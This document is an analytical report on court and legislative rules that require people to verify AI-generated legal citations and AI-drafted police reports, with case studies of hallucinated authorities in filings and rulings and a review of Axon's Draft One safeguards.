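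The appendix containing New York's verification rule is headed "Model Rule", though most summaries present the rule as a duty on every filer. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) describes the 2025 proposal, under which individual judges could decide whether to adopt the rule. But the court system's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026) tells lawyers they are "required" to carry out the review. The difference may matter little in practice, because under an older state rule, a signature on any court paper already certifies that the paper contains no false statements of material fact and no frivolous legal arguments.

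### Rules that apply to every filing

In Florida, anyone who signs a court filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The state's Supreme Court added this requirement in an amendment issued in May 2026 and effective 15 June. Ambrogi (2026), a legal journalist, reports that the court wanted one statewide rule to replace the various orders of lower courts. The court did not consult the public before issuing the amendment, but took comments until 11 August. Judges may punish a violation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a hearing.

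The wording clearly covers invented cases and wrong references, but it is less clear whether it covers a real decision that does not support the point it is cited for. A lawyer could argue that such a case is "accurately cited" because it exists and its name, volume and page are correct. A judge might well reject that argument, but the rule would be stronger if its wording excluded it, since misused authorities are common in Charlotin's database. The duty to verify also does not cover facts.

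The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), dated 26 June, proposes a broader rule. By signing any filing, a person would state that they had read it and "verified its accuracy", and in particular that nobody had made up the citations, quotations or holdings in it. A matching rule for appeals would also cover citations to the record, meaning the evidence and documents from the trial. According to the explanatory comment, unchecked AI was the main reason for the change, but verification matters whether or not anyone used AI. The comment also excludes disputes over how to interpret a real case, so a lawyer with an aggressive reading of a decision should be safe.

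The signer represents that the filing has a basis in law and fact only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the statement about verification has no such qualification. A lawyer who honestly believed a fake case was real but never looked it up would therefore have made a false representation. The draft still directs judges to presume good faith, to keep sanctions proportionate and, before dismissing a case, either to try lesser sanctions or to explain why they would not work.

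The court expected the new rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, after comments closed on 1 September. It had not issued a final version by 4 September, the date of the latest order in the Supreme Court of Texas' *Rules Advisories*, so the wording above is from the proposal.

The table compares the main designs. "Steps recorded" means that the signer must write down how they checked.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | AI use disclosed? | Steps recorded? | Facts covered? | Sanctions named |
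|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starr's order, Texas (2023) | Appearing in a case | Yes, by choice of statement | No | Yes, in AI-drafted text | Striking filings if there is no certificate; Rule 11 |
| Fifth Circuit proposal (2023, not adopted) | Any brief | Yes, by tick box | No | Yes, in AI-drafted text | Striking; unspecified sanctions |
| Cronan's rule, New York (2025) | AI use | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes | Striking; unspecified sanctions |
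| Oklahoma Rule 1.17 (2026) | AI use | No | No | Yes, in text AI produced or modified | Waiver of the issue; striking; contempt |
| New York Part 161, model rule (2026) | AI use | No | No | Yes, if fabricated | "Sanction or other remedial action" |
| New York bankruptcy Rule 9011-1 | AI use | No | No | Yes, in AI-generated content | Through the bankruptcy version of Rule 11 |
| Florida Rule 2.515 (2026) | Any filing | No | No | No | Reprimand, contempt, striking, dismissal, costs, fees |
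| Texas Rule 13 (2026, proposed) | Any filing | No | No | Yes | As in Florida, with lesser sanctions first |

Only Cronan requires a written account of the check, but a New York bankruptcy judge found another way to get evidence of it. According to Ropes & Gray, in *Stern v. Molina* (2025), a dispute over altered and fake decisions, he ordered a party to swear with every later filing that he had verified each authority, and to keep a complete copy of each one until the case closed. Keeping copies adds little work for someone who has opened the sources, but anyone who hasn't would have to look for them and would discover that a fake case cannot be found.

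### Do the rules repeat existing duties?

Critics have a good case against the simplest orders. One federal judge in Illinois tells anyone using AI to comply with Rule 11 and other relevant rules, which they must do anyway. The Northern District of Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites Grossman's work questioning the need for anything beyond existing rules. In Oklahoma, presiding judge Gary Lumpkin signed the new rule and wrote separately that a lawyer's signature already certifies that every citation and quotation is accurate.

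The argument is weaker where the old duty was narrow. Under the current Texas rule, a signer certifies having read the paper, and violates the rule only if the paper is groundless and also brought in bad faith or to harass someone. LoDuca read his filing of 1 March 2023. A Texas lawyer who did the same could argue that he was careless but had no bad motive, and might escape that rule altogether. The proposal would make failure to verify a violation in itself. It would also help with the problem Judge Castel faced, of having to find bad faith because he was acting under Rule 11 on his own initiative.

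*Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023) makes a different criticism, that rules vary from one courtroom to the next. It recommends court-wide rules, adopted after public comment, in place of individual judges' orders. The New York committee that drafted Part 161 agreed that a patchwork was hard to follow. Greenberg Traurig's examples support this. Nancy Bannon, a state judge in Manhattan, required a certificate with every motion, whether or not anyone had used AI, and wanted to know which program had written which parts. Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in the same city, requires disclosure when AI helps to prepare a document and a certificate when it drafts one, but no certificate when it only does research, which is what Schwartz wanted from ChatGPT.

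### Should lawyers have to disclose AI use?

The dispute over deterrence is about whether filers must disclose AI use. The Institute for Justice opposed the Fifth Circuit's tick boxes but was willing to accept a certificate that a human had reviewed any AI-generated text, as long as the filer did not have to reveal whether there was any. New York's committee similarly reasoned that once someone has checked a paper properly, the court does not need to know how they drafted it. Its policy applies only when a paper is filed, so a judge who finds a suspicious citation can still ask where it came from.

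Scott Palk, a federal judge in Oklahoma, takes the opposite view. Under his *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, filers must name the specific tool they used and certify that they have checked its output. The disclosure could help a judge or an opponent decide where to look first. But it becomes less useful as more filings include it, and a careful opponent should look up every citation anyway.

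Disclosure also doesn't correct errors. In *Perez v. Evans* (2025), a man without a lawyer stated seventeen times in one filing that he was using ChatGPT, but the filing still contained invented citations and quotations. Judge Broderick called hallucinations "a tremendous waste" of time but imposed no sanction, partly because the man had been open about it. That was humane, and punishing candour would have taught people to hide their use of AI. Still, the court and the other side had to deal with the false citations.

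When a duty applies only to filers who use AI, a dishonest filer can also dispute that it applied by denying AI use. In *Ader v. Ader* (2025), Ropes & Gray report, lawyers accused of citing fake cases "vehemently" denied using unvetted AI and insisted that nobody could prove otherwise. They later admitted that they had used it. A judge applying Florida's rule would not need to decide whether the lawyers had used AI, because it would be enough that the cases did not exist.

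An outright ban makes the problem worse. One judge's order in the Northern District of Ohio, *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, prohibits using AI to prepare any filing but exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw. Westlaw now provides AI-generated answers, so a lawyer could comply with the order while relying on text that nobody has checked. New York's committee rejected a ban partly because people can use AI without knowing it.

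Disclosure rules could plausibly discourage useful work with AI, particularly among lawyers who often appear before the same judge and value their reputation there, but no one seems to have measured this. The concern gives little reason to oppose a rule that requires only verification, because that rule adds work only for people who would otherwise have skipped the check.

### People without lawyers

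In federal court, Rule 11 already binds anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, so it is only partly true there that new rules extend the duty to them, as supporters often say. Florida's new rule does extend it, because the state's signature rule had previously required a certification only from attorneys. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a rule that also covers both attorneys and self-represented people, and applies to evidence produced by AI as well as legal authorities. Amendments proposed by the State Bar of California would bind only lawyers, because they would change the profession's conduct rules.

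The better argument is that people without lawyers need a warning. Lawyers hear about fake citations from colleagues, training courses and the legal press, while a tenant fighting an eviction may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. According to the New York State Unified Court System, courts usually only warn unrepresented people, though a Missouri court dismissed one man's appeal and imposed a $10,000 sanction. The committee considered it vital that its model rule tell people plainly that AI tools produce hallucinations.

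But these rules only warn people who read them. In Florida and Texas, signing a filing makes the signer responsible for verifying it. This spares everyone a form, but a person can sign without knowing what the signature means. Cronan's form is more work, but it shows people the duty as they file, provided they know they have to attach it. Courts could get most of the benefit by printing one sentence about checking citations above the signature line on their standard forms. The New York committee was also considering adding guidance to the written information people receive at the start of a case, and videos to the courts' help page.

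### England looks beyond the signer

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with the same problem in two cases that it heard together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Ayinde*, a housing claim against a London council, a barrister still in training had cited five decisions that did not exist. *Al-Haroun* was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and a related company. The claimant's side cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Victoria Sharp, the senior judge, found it extraordinary that the solicitor had depended on his client for legal research, rather than the other way round.

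The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. In *Ayinde* it decided that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not begin them, partly because of her inexperience and questions about her supervision.

English lawyers already had plenty of guidance telling them to check AI research against authoritative sources, but Sharp concluded that guidance alone was not enough. Rather than design a new certificate, she called on managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers (the groups in which self-employed barristers practise) to take practical measures. At future hearings of this kind, judges will ask whether those leaders took such measures.

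This addresses a gap in the American rules, most of which focus on the signer. A junior lawyer with no database access and an impossible deadline can sign a certificate without checking the citations. Her managing partner can pay for the database and stop unchecked briefs from leaving the office. However, Sharp left the measures undefined, so a firm could respond with another memo telling staff to be careful.

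The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted in early 2026 on whether the courts need formal rules. It provisionally saw no need for a general declaration of AI use in documents for which a named lawyer takes professional responsibility. For trial witness statements, however, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content. These statements are supposed to be in the witness's own words, and there may be no outside source for checking changes made by AI.

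### Whether certificates reduce false citations

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing false citations in courts with and without a certification rule, or before and after one took effect. The available reports show only that the rules and the errors have increased together. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes more judges adopting certificates as lawyers keep getting into trouble. This doesn't show that certificates fail, since judges tend to adopt them in response to false citations. Charlotin's count has slowed recently, but he largely credits better AI tools, so the slowdown doesn't show that certificates work.

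Court decisions are also a poor measure of whether these rules work. A judge who demands certificates is probably more alert to fake cases and may catch a larger share of them, so reports of fake cases could rise even if a rule made them less common. A fair test would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a rule took effect. Florida and New York are good places to do this because their statewide rules took effect within two weeks of each other in June 2026 and differ on whether AI use triggers the duty. Researchers could compare both with states that didn't change their rules over the same months, to help separate the effect of the rules from that of better AI models.

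## When an existing review fails: Sullivan and Cromwell and two federal judges

Most court rules require the signer to verify a filing but don't specify how. Large law firms and judges' offices often have their own procedure, in which colleagues or software check the citations before a document goes out. On 18 April Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, admitted to a bankruptcy judge that its review had missed AI hallucinations in an emergency motion. The summer before, two federal judges had withdrawn rulings after staff used AI. Both judges normally put drafts through several levels of review, but these two drafts had not gone through it.

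### The Prince Global motion

Sullivan & Cromwell filed the motion on 9 April 2026 with Martin Glenn, the chief bankruptcy judge in Manhattan. Its clients were liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of 30 companies linked to the Prince Group. Glenn's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* recounts that American prosecutors accuse the group's chairman of overseeing compounds in Cambodia where trafficked workers had to defraud people online. The liquidators wanted to protect the companies' American assets and demand documents. They asked for the first order *ex parte*, meaning before the judge had heard from the other side, so if Glenn had granted it at once, no opponent would have read the motion first.

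Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm opposing the liquidators on behalf of 25 of the companies, spotted the errors. Andrew Dietderich, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner who signed the apology, learned of them on the evening of Thursday 16 April. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise. On Saturday he sent Glenn a letter with a schedule of corrections and promised a corrected motion the same day.

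Of the schedule's 42 entries, 21 concern the motion, and some of those correct several mistakes at once. The other 21 concern five more documents from the same case, which the firm re-read after the warning. Dietderich described these errors as mostly clerical and did not believe AI had caused them. He may be right, although two of the corrections replace the subtitles of real reports by the United Nations and Amnesty International. Either a language model or a person working from memory could easily get a subtitle wrong.

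Some errors in the motion were substantive. The motion quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as permitting relief "on an ex parte basis". Boies Schiller's clients objected that the Code does not say this, and Sullivan & Cromwell deleted the claim. This was one of the most dangerous errors in the document because the false quotation supported the request to act without hearing the other side. Other corrections changed only a page number. For *Soundview Elite*, a bankruptcy decision, the firm had to correct the volume, page and year.

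### What the firm's safeguards covered

Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks who has done so. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and warns that failing to verify AI output breaks firm policy. The office manual also requires them to verify every answer and citation. The firm has a general procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone has used AI. Dietderich wrote that the lawyers on the motion had not followed the AI policy. The citation review had then missed both the AI errors and others that seemed at least partly human.

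He could therefore tell Glenn that the firm tracks its training. He offered no similar record of who had opened the sources cited in the motion, and he described no step that would have prevented the motion from being filed until someone had opened them.

Ignorance of AI is unlikely to explain the failure. Lat, who writes about the legal profession, points out in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that the firm advises OpenAI on the safe and ethical deployment of AI. He praises Dietderich for signing the letter alone and blaming nobody, but assumes that a junior lawyer had done the research. If so, the work was divided much as in *Mata*, where LoDuca signed what Schwartz had researched. Senior partners at large firms rarely look up cases themselves, so when they sign, they are mostly vouching for other people's checking.

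### Did anyone look up the citations?

Dietderich wrote that the review "did not identify" the errors. Reviewers may have opened the sources and missed the mistakes, or they may never have opened them. The number of errors is some evidence of which happened. If a reviewer had only a 10% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of missing all 42 would be 0.9⁴², or about 1%. That assumes the same review covered all six documents. For the 21 entries in the motion alone, the chance is 0.9²¹, or about 11%, which is too high to rule out a very careless review.

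But someone who opens a source should catch far more than one error in ten. With a 50% chance of catching each error, a reviewer would miss all 21 in about one of every two million reviews.

The errors are not really independent, so missing all of them is more likely than these figures suggest. A single decision, *BYJU's Alpha*, needed corrections in four paragraphs, and a reviewer who skipped that case would have missed all four. The schedule also lists only the errors that remained. If reviewers had already removed others, they did not miss everything, and the calculation does not apply. But the draft would then have contained more errors to begin with. For 21 to remain, a review that catches half of all errors would have to start with about 42, and one that catches 90% would have to start with about 210, which is hard to believe for a single motion.

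The most plausible explanation is that nobody opened most of the sources. A reviewer who only confirmed that each case existed would also have missed the wrong page numbers, and perhaps the false quotations. A log of what the reviewers looked at would have shown which happened.

### How the judge responded

Glenn held a hearing on 22 April and granted the corrected motion the next day. His 36-page opinion does not mention AI, the errors or sanctions. It cites three decisions that appear in the firm's schedule, including *Soundview Elite*, with the corrected volume and page. He may well have known these cases already, but a judge who copied the citation from the original motion would have repeated its mistake in a published ruling.

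Sullivan & Cromwell was still acting for the liquidators in June, when the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York recognised the foreign liquidation. Law360's news page for the case, *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026), lists no sanctions up to 22 June. Glenn gave no reason for his silence. But the firm had admitted everything within two days of learning about the errors, which is what Judge Castel had wanted from the lawyers in *Mata*. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that another firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, has since apologised to Delaware's Chancery Court for AI errors and asked it not to impose sanctions.

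A quick confession limits the damage and deserves some leniency, but it does little to make the next motion more accurate. Dietderich said only that the firm was "evaluating" whether to improve its training and review.

### Two rulings that skipped the review

In July 2025, lawyers in two unrelated federal cases told the judges that their rulings contained serious errors. Senate Judiciary Committee chair Chuck Grassley later asked both judges whether AI was responsible, and they replied through Robert Conrad, the director of the federal courts' administrative office. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, blamed an intern's use of ChatGPT, and Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, blamed a law clerk's use of Perplexity, an AI search tool. The table summarizes what they reported, and its descriptions of the errors come from Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to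 Use of AI* (2025).

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Opinion in a securities case against CorMedix, 30 June 2025 | Temporary restraining order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, 20 July 2025 |
| Use of AI | A law school intern did legal research with ChatGPT | A law clerk used Perplexity as a drafting assistant |
| Errors | Quotations that did not exist | Parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case |
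| Who raised them | Defence lawyers, after 22 days | The defendants, within three days |
| Remedies | A written ban on generative AI for researching or drafting rulings; unspecified improvements to the review | A second law clerk reviews every draft; staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

In their letters, the two judges explain the failure in almost identical words. Every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but in each case an early draft reached the docket, the court's public record, without that review. Neither judge explained who had put the draft there. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed the rulings. If so, they signed before the review that should have come first.

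The review may have been excellent, but staff could publish a ruling without it. At Sullivan & Cromwell, by contrast, the firm says a review took place and missed the errors. Adding reviewers would not fix the first problem if a draft can still bypass them. The person who posts rulings needs a way to tell that the review is finished, and an instruction to refuse any ruling that hasn't completed it.

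Neals concentrated on the use of AI. His office already banned it, but only verbally, and the intern broke both that ban and the law school's policy. A written ban is harder to forget or misunderstand. But an intern who breaks one will probably not mention it, so reviewers still have to assume that any draft may contain AI output. Neals noted that ordinary research tools now contain AI that users cannot avoid. The citation-checking software in both judges' offices also uses AI, so their law clerks have to verify its results.

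Wingate's remedies are more concrete. Nobody can print a non-existent case from Westlaw, and anyone handling the draft can see whether the printouts are there. A colleague who posts rulings could look for them first, although Wingate did not say that anyone does. The printouts are evidence that the check was done, like the copies of authorities that the New York bankruptcy judge made a party keep.

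But the printouts would not have caught the worst errors in Wingate's own order, which named the wrong parties and described allegations that nobody made. To catch those, the second clerk has to compare the order with the complaint and the other papers in the case, and Wingate did not say whether the new review includes this. Naming the wrong people in a court order is serious for the parties, whatever the cause. In an order of 1 August, Wingate had called the errors "clerical". He later said he meant a failure to confirm information rather than a mistake in the core legal reasoning.

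Conrad sent federal judges interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. Neals quotes it as allowing "use of and experimentation with AI tools" while preserving the courts' integrity and independence. The guidance is meant as "temporary guideposts" until the courts adopt something permanent, and Neals describes his own ban as a stopgap until then. Grassley wants formal rules. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he credits the two judges for their answers but argues that blaming an intern or a clerk "ultimately doesn't matter", because a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief that way.

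He is right about responsibility, and the case for a compulsory check is arguably stronger for judges than for lawyers. A judge can punish a lawyer for a false citation, but the parties cannot fine a judge, though they can ask for a correction or appeal. Until they do, the ruling stands and other people may rely on it. Both judges removed their faulty rulings from public view partly because they feared people without lawyers might cite them.

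### Two firms and no check

A second reviewer helps most when both reviewers work independently. If each catches 80% of errors, only 4% get past both. But if each checks less carefully because the other is there, together they can miss more errors than one reviewer working alone.

This seems to have happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute in which two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the same client. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates. The lawyers there worked it into the final text without knowing, or asking, whether AI had produced the research. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed to manage part of the case, describes these events in a 2025 sanctions order for the U.S. District Court for the Central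 District of California.

About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. Wilner discovered the problem because the brief interested him. It quoted a long passage from a California decision, *National Steel Products*, that strongly supported the client's argument about which insurance files State Farm could keep secret. He opened the decision on Westlaw to read more and could not find the passage.

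He emailed the lawyers about two authorities that he could not confirm. Later that day K&L Gates sent a new version without them, and an associate thanked him for catching errors that had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The lawyers had treated his email as a list of corrections, but finding two bad authorities out of 27 was also reason enough to check the other 25.

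Wilner considered the resubmission perhaps the worst part of the affair. He struck the briefs, refused the client's requests for State Farm's documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered his own fees for dealing with the problem. The lawyers argued that the hallucinations were not far from the real law, which Wilner called "a pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". He had come close to including the false material in one of his own orders.

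He imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer, because they had confessed fully and he saw the affair as a "collective debacle". That description is fair, and the weakness in the arrangement was that no one person had the job of checking the brief. Copeland could expect the firm that finished the brief to check it, while the lawyers at K&L Gates could assume that he had done proper research. A named checker would have had to open the sources no matter who had found them. A rule that lawyers label AI-written drafts when they pass them on would also have helped, though a good checker should not need the warning.

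The client, Jacqueline Lacey, did not have to pay any of the money. But Wilner acknowledged that she would bear the consequences of losing the requests, through no fault of her own.

### The lawyer who gets the brief last

Many American courts expect lawyers from elsewhere to work with local counsel, a lawyer who practises in that court and often files the papers. Local counsel may not see a brief until it is nearly due. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware, where the court had discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief from the previous year. The judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The judge spared the third, the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its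 errors.

It seems fair to punish the people who controlled the research and the timing more heavily than the local lawyer, for whom the finding of misconduct is still unpleasant. But local counsel may be the last person who can stop a bad brief. If receiving a draft late excuses local lawyers from checking it, they have less reason to insist on seeing drafts early, and their colleagues have less reason to send them early.

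If a mandatory check blocked filing until someone had verified the brief, local counsel who reached the deadline without that verification would have to ask the court for more time or file a shorter brief with fewer authorities. Either would be awkward, and some deadlines cannot move, so he would have a strong incentive to agree with the other lawyers in advance on who checks the citations and by when.

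### When both sides fail to check

Boies Schiller, Avianca's lawyers and the defence lawyers in the cases before Judges Neals and Wingate caught errors that the authors should have found. Opponents have every reason to attack a brief, which may tempt authors to rely on them as a final check.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case in northern Mississippi, the Louisiana lawyer Tom Withers claimed that the city had not paid his fees for work connected to a solar power project, according to The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026). Verification failed completely, and lawyers on both sides filed papers with hallucinated citations. Judge Sharion Aycock called this "an unusual scenario" in her order of 8 June 2026 and blamed the lawyers' practice of "blindly relying on technology", according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge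 to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026).

Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers, two from each side. Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) reports fines totaling $8,000. Two of the four had been appearing *pro hac vice*, or by special permission, because they did not belong to that court's bar. Aycock revoked the permission and barred them from the district for two years. One was a Texas-based lawyer for the city, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* (2026). 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* quotes Aycock's warning about the "risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp", which also applies to the Delaware local counsel.

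The two sides' failures were probably related. Lawyers who do not open the sources for their own brief are unlikely to open their opponent's, especially if both have the same heavy workload and software. As unchecked AI drafting spreads, opponents become a weaker safeguard in the cases that need one. Even careful firms are inconsistent. Lat notes that Boies Schiller had filed AI errors of its own in 2025 and later failed to catch errors in a co-counsel's filing in another case. Lawyers may read an opponent's brief with more suspicion than an ally's.

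Some filings have no opponent to check them before the judge rules, as with the *ex parte* order that Sullivan & Cromwell wanted. In others, the opponent has no lawyer or can't afford a legal database. The judge is then the only reader who might look up the cases, as Wilner did. In *Withers*, the check came too late to save the trial. Aycock cancelled it, leaving both the city and a man suing over legal fees without their lawyers.

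## Police reports: laws that require a signature and a record

A police report can help put someone in jail before any defence lawyer has read it. It consists mostly of facts rather than citations, but the police often have a recording to check them against. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that turns the audio from such a recording into a draft report. California and Utah have both passed laws that require an officer to sign for the accuracy of an AI-written report, but only California's also requires the police to keep the AI's draft.

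### From body camera to report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer drafts a report with the software. When she stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can ask for a draft. She selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words. Draft One suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and she can type or dictate them. It then produces a narrative in the first person, as if she had written it. She can discard the narrative or insert it into her report and edit it.

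The software works only from words. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated it and describes it as a variant of ChatGPT that does not process the video (EFF, 2025). If a man silently drops a knife, the draft will leave it out unless somebody mentions it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to narrate what they see and repeat what people tell them. That should produce fuller drafts, but a draft could then state an officer's guess at the scene ("he's reaching for something") as fact.

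Where the audio lacked a necessary detail, the draft has a blank marked "[INSERT]", and the officer must deal with every blank before she can submit the report. She then types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believes it matches her recollection. In departments that use Axon's records system, the report then goes to a supervisor. Elsewhere, she pastes the text into the department's system.

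The default statement makes the officer's memory the standard for accuracy. Memory is the only source for some of the report, since a camera does not record smells or anything that happens behind it. But the recording is a more reliable source for what a witness said. Axon makes the recording available next to the draft, but the sign-off does not require the officer to play it, and some users may not be able to. When a department creates a new user role, people in that role can read transcripts and use Draft One, but they cannot view footage until an administrator allows it. Until then, they can compare the draft only with the transcript, which may be the source of an error.

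### Safeguards that a department controls

Axon leaves most of the stronger safeguards to each police department. The table follows the May 2026 guide.

| Safeguard | What it does | What the department controls |
|---|---|---|
| [INSERT] blanks | Block submission until the officer fills in or deletes them | The guide lists no way to turn them off |
| Planted errors | Add absurd sentences that the officer must delete before submitting | Optional |
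| Minimum edits | Require changes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Optional; can block the report or only warn the officer |
| Limits by incident | Prevent drafts for chosen incidents; by default, for felonies and whenever there was an arrest | Can lift the limits |
| Signed statement | Makes the officer type her name | Can rewrite the statement; the guide lists no way to turn it off |
| Keeping the original draft | Stores the AI's version before the officer edits it | Off unless the department turns it on |

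One of Axon's examples of a planted error is a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer who has to find it must at least skim the text, which has some value. But skimming is enough, so finding it is poor evidence that she would notice a wrong name and a poor basis for estimating how many realistic errors she would miss.

The minimum-edit setting is easier to satisfy without checking anything, because moving words around counts as changing them. When set to 10%, it also requires an officer to alter 40 words of a 400-word draft that is already accurate.

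In departments that paste the text into another company's system, an officer can copy up to half of the draft in total without signing, as long as each passage is no more than 250 characters. EFF also found that Axon had told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers get around the guardrails at least three times.

Axon's audit trail is more useful here. If Draft One blocks a report about a felony and the officer then relabels the incident to get a draft, the trail shows both requests, but a supervisor still has to check it.

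### Why the missing draft matters

EFF based its July 2025 findings on police reports, emails, software settings and Axon's manuals. At the time, Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version, and the text disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs showed little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list which reports had come from Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it requires a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name.

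At a roundtable on Draft One, an Axon manager had already said the company did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike an officer's own drafts, has two authors. That distinction seems right, because earlier versions are needed to show who wrote a sentence only when there is more than one author.

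Suppose a report states that a suspect admitted taking a phone, when on the recording he only said "yeah" while the officer was talking. The software may have treated the "yeah" as a confession, a possibility EFF raises, and the officer failed to correct it. Or the draft may have been right and the officer added the admission herself. The signed report would be the same in both cases. Nor does an accurate report show whether the draft was accurate from the start or needed five corrections. Without the drafts, a department can't work out how often the software is wrong or how often its officers notice, and a defence lawyer can't test an officer's claim to have reviewed the text carefully.

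The first draft alone does not show whether the officer read or checked the passages she left unchanged. Draft One also records that an officer typed or dictated details before it wrote the draft, but it does not store the details themselves, so a false statement in the draft could have come from her. To tell the software's errors from the officer's, police would need to keep those details too.

Edits could apparently be measured even when departments had no drafts to look at. Axon's *DraftOne Edit Analysis Portal Document* (June 2025) describes software that compares generated drafts with the reports officers submit and stores the results.

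### California's law and Utah's

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025. According to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), the bill's sponsor was the California Public Defenders Association, whose members have an interest in seeing what the AI wrote. Utah's law had already taken effect on 7 May 2025. The table compares the text of the California Legislature's *California SB 524* with that of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

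| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Official reports that AI wrote fully or partly | Police reports and "other law enforcement record[s]" that generative AI wrote fully or partly |
| Disclosure | A set sentence, plus the name of every AI program used | A disclaimer that the document contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The officer verifies having reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct" | The author certifies having read and reviewed the document for accuracy |
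| First draft | The agency keeps it as long as the official report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Identifies who used the AI and which footage, for as long as the agency keeps the report | No requirement |

California's signature requirement is the stronger of the two because the officer must vouch for the facts, not just for having read them. Neither law requires the officer to compare the report with the recording.

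The audit trail also records less than a verification log would. It identifies the footage used for the draft, but not whether anyone watched it afterwards. The legislature narrowed this part of the bill before passing it. Another amendment provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, presumably so that a lawyer can't treat the software's mistake as the officer's earlier account. This is fair to officers and gives them one less reason to resist keeping drafts.

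Utah's approach costs a department almost nothing, but if a report turns out to be wrong, the certification is the only evidence that anyone checked it. Stephanie Pitcher, the state senator behind the law, tried to expand it in 2026. Her bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish which safeguard settings they require, which they leave unused and which they let staff bypass. Two departments with the same software can have very different checks, and the bill would have let the public see those differences. It passed the Senate 28–0. The House killed it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2026).

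### The laws in 2026

Nobody appears to have published an audit of compliance with either law, so the evidence is thin. The clearest effect of California's law, SB 524, has been on Axon's product, Draft One. When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One then kept no record of who wrote what, which created a problem for departments that used it. Axon scheduled a feature for December 2025 that lets a department keep the original drafts, and says in its guide that the feature supports new legislation.

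The feature is off by default, so a California department that doesn't change the settings can still break the law. Another option deletes a draft when the department deletes the footage. Using that option would also be unlawful if the department keeps the report longer than the footage, and Axon advises departments in that position not to use it.

The San Diego Police Department at first complied with SB 524 by prohibiting AI-written reports. Its order on the law notes that every agency needs a policy on such reports, whether or not it has any AI programs. But on 31 July the department asked companies for information about software to help officers write reports (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). It estimated that a contract would be worth between $500,000 and $3 million and wanted officers to keep control over the content. The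 request does not commit the department to buying anything.

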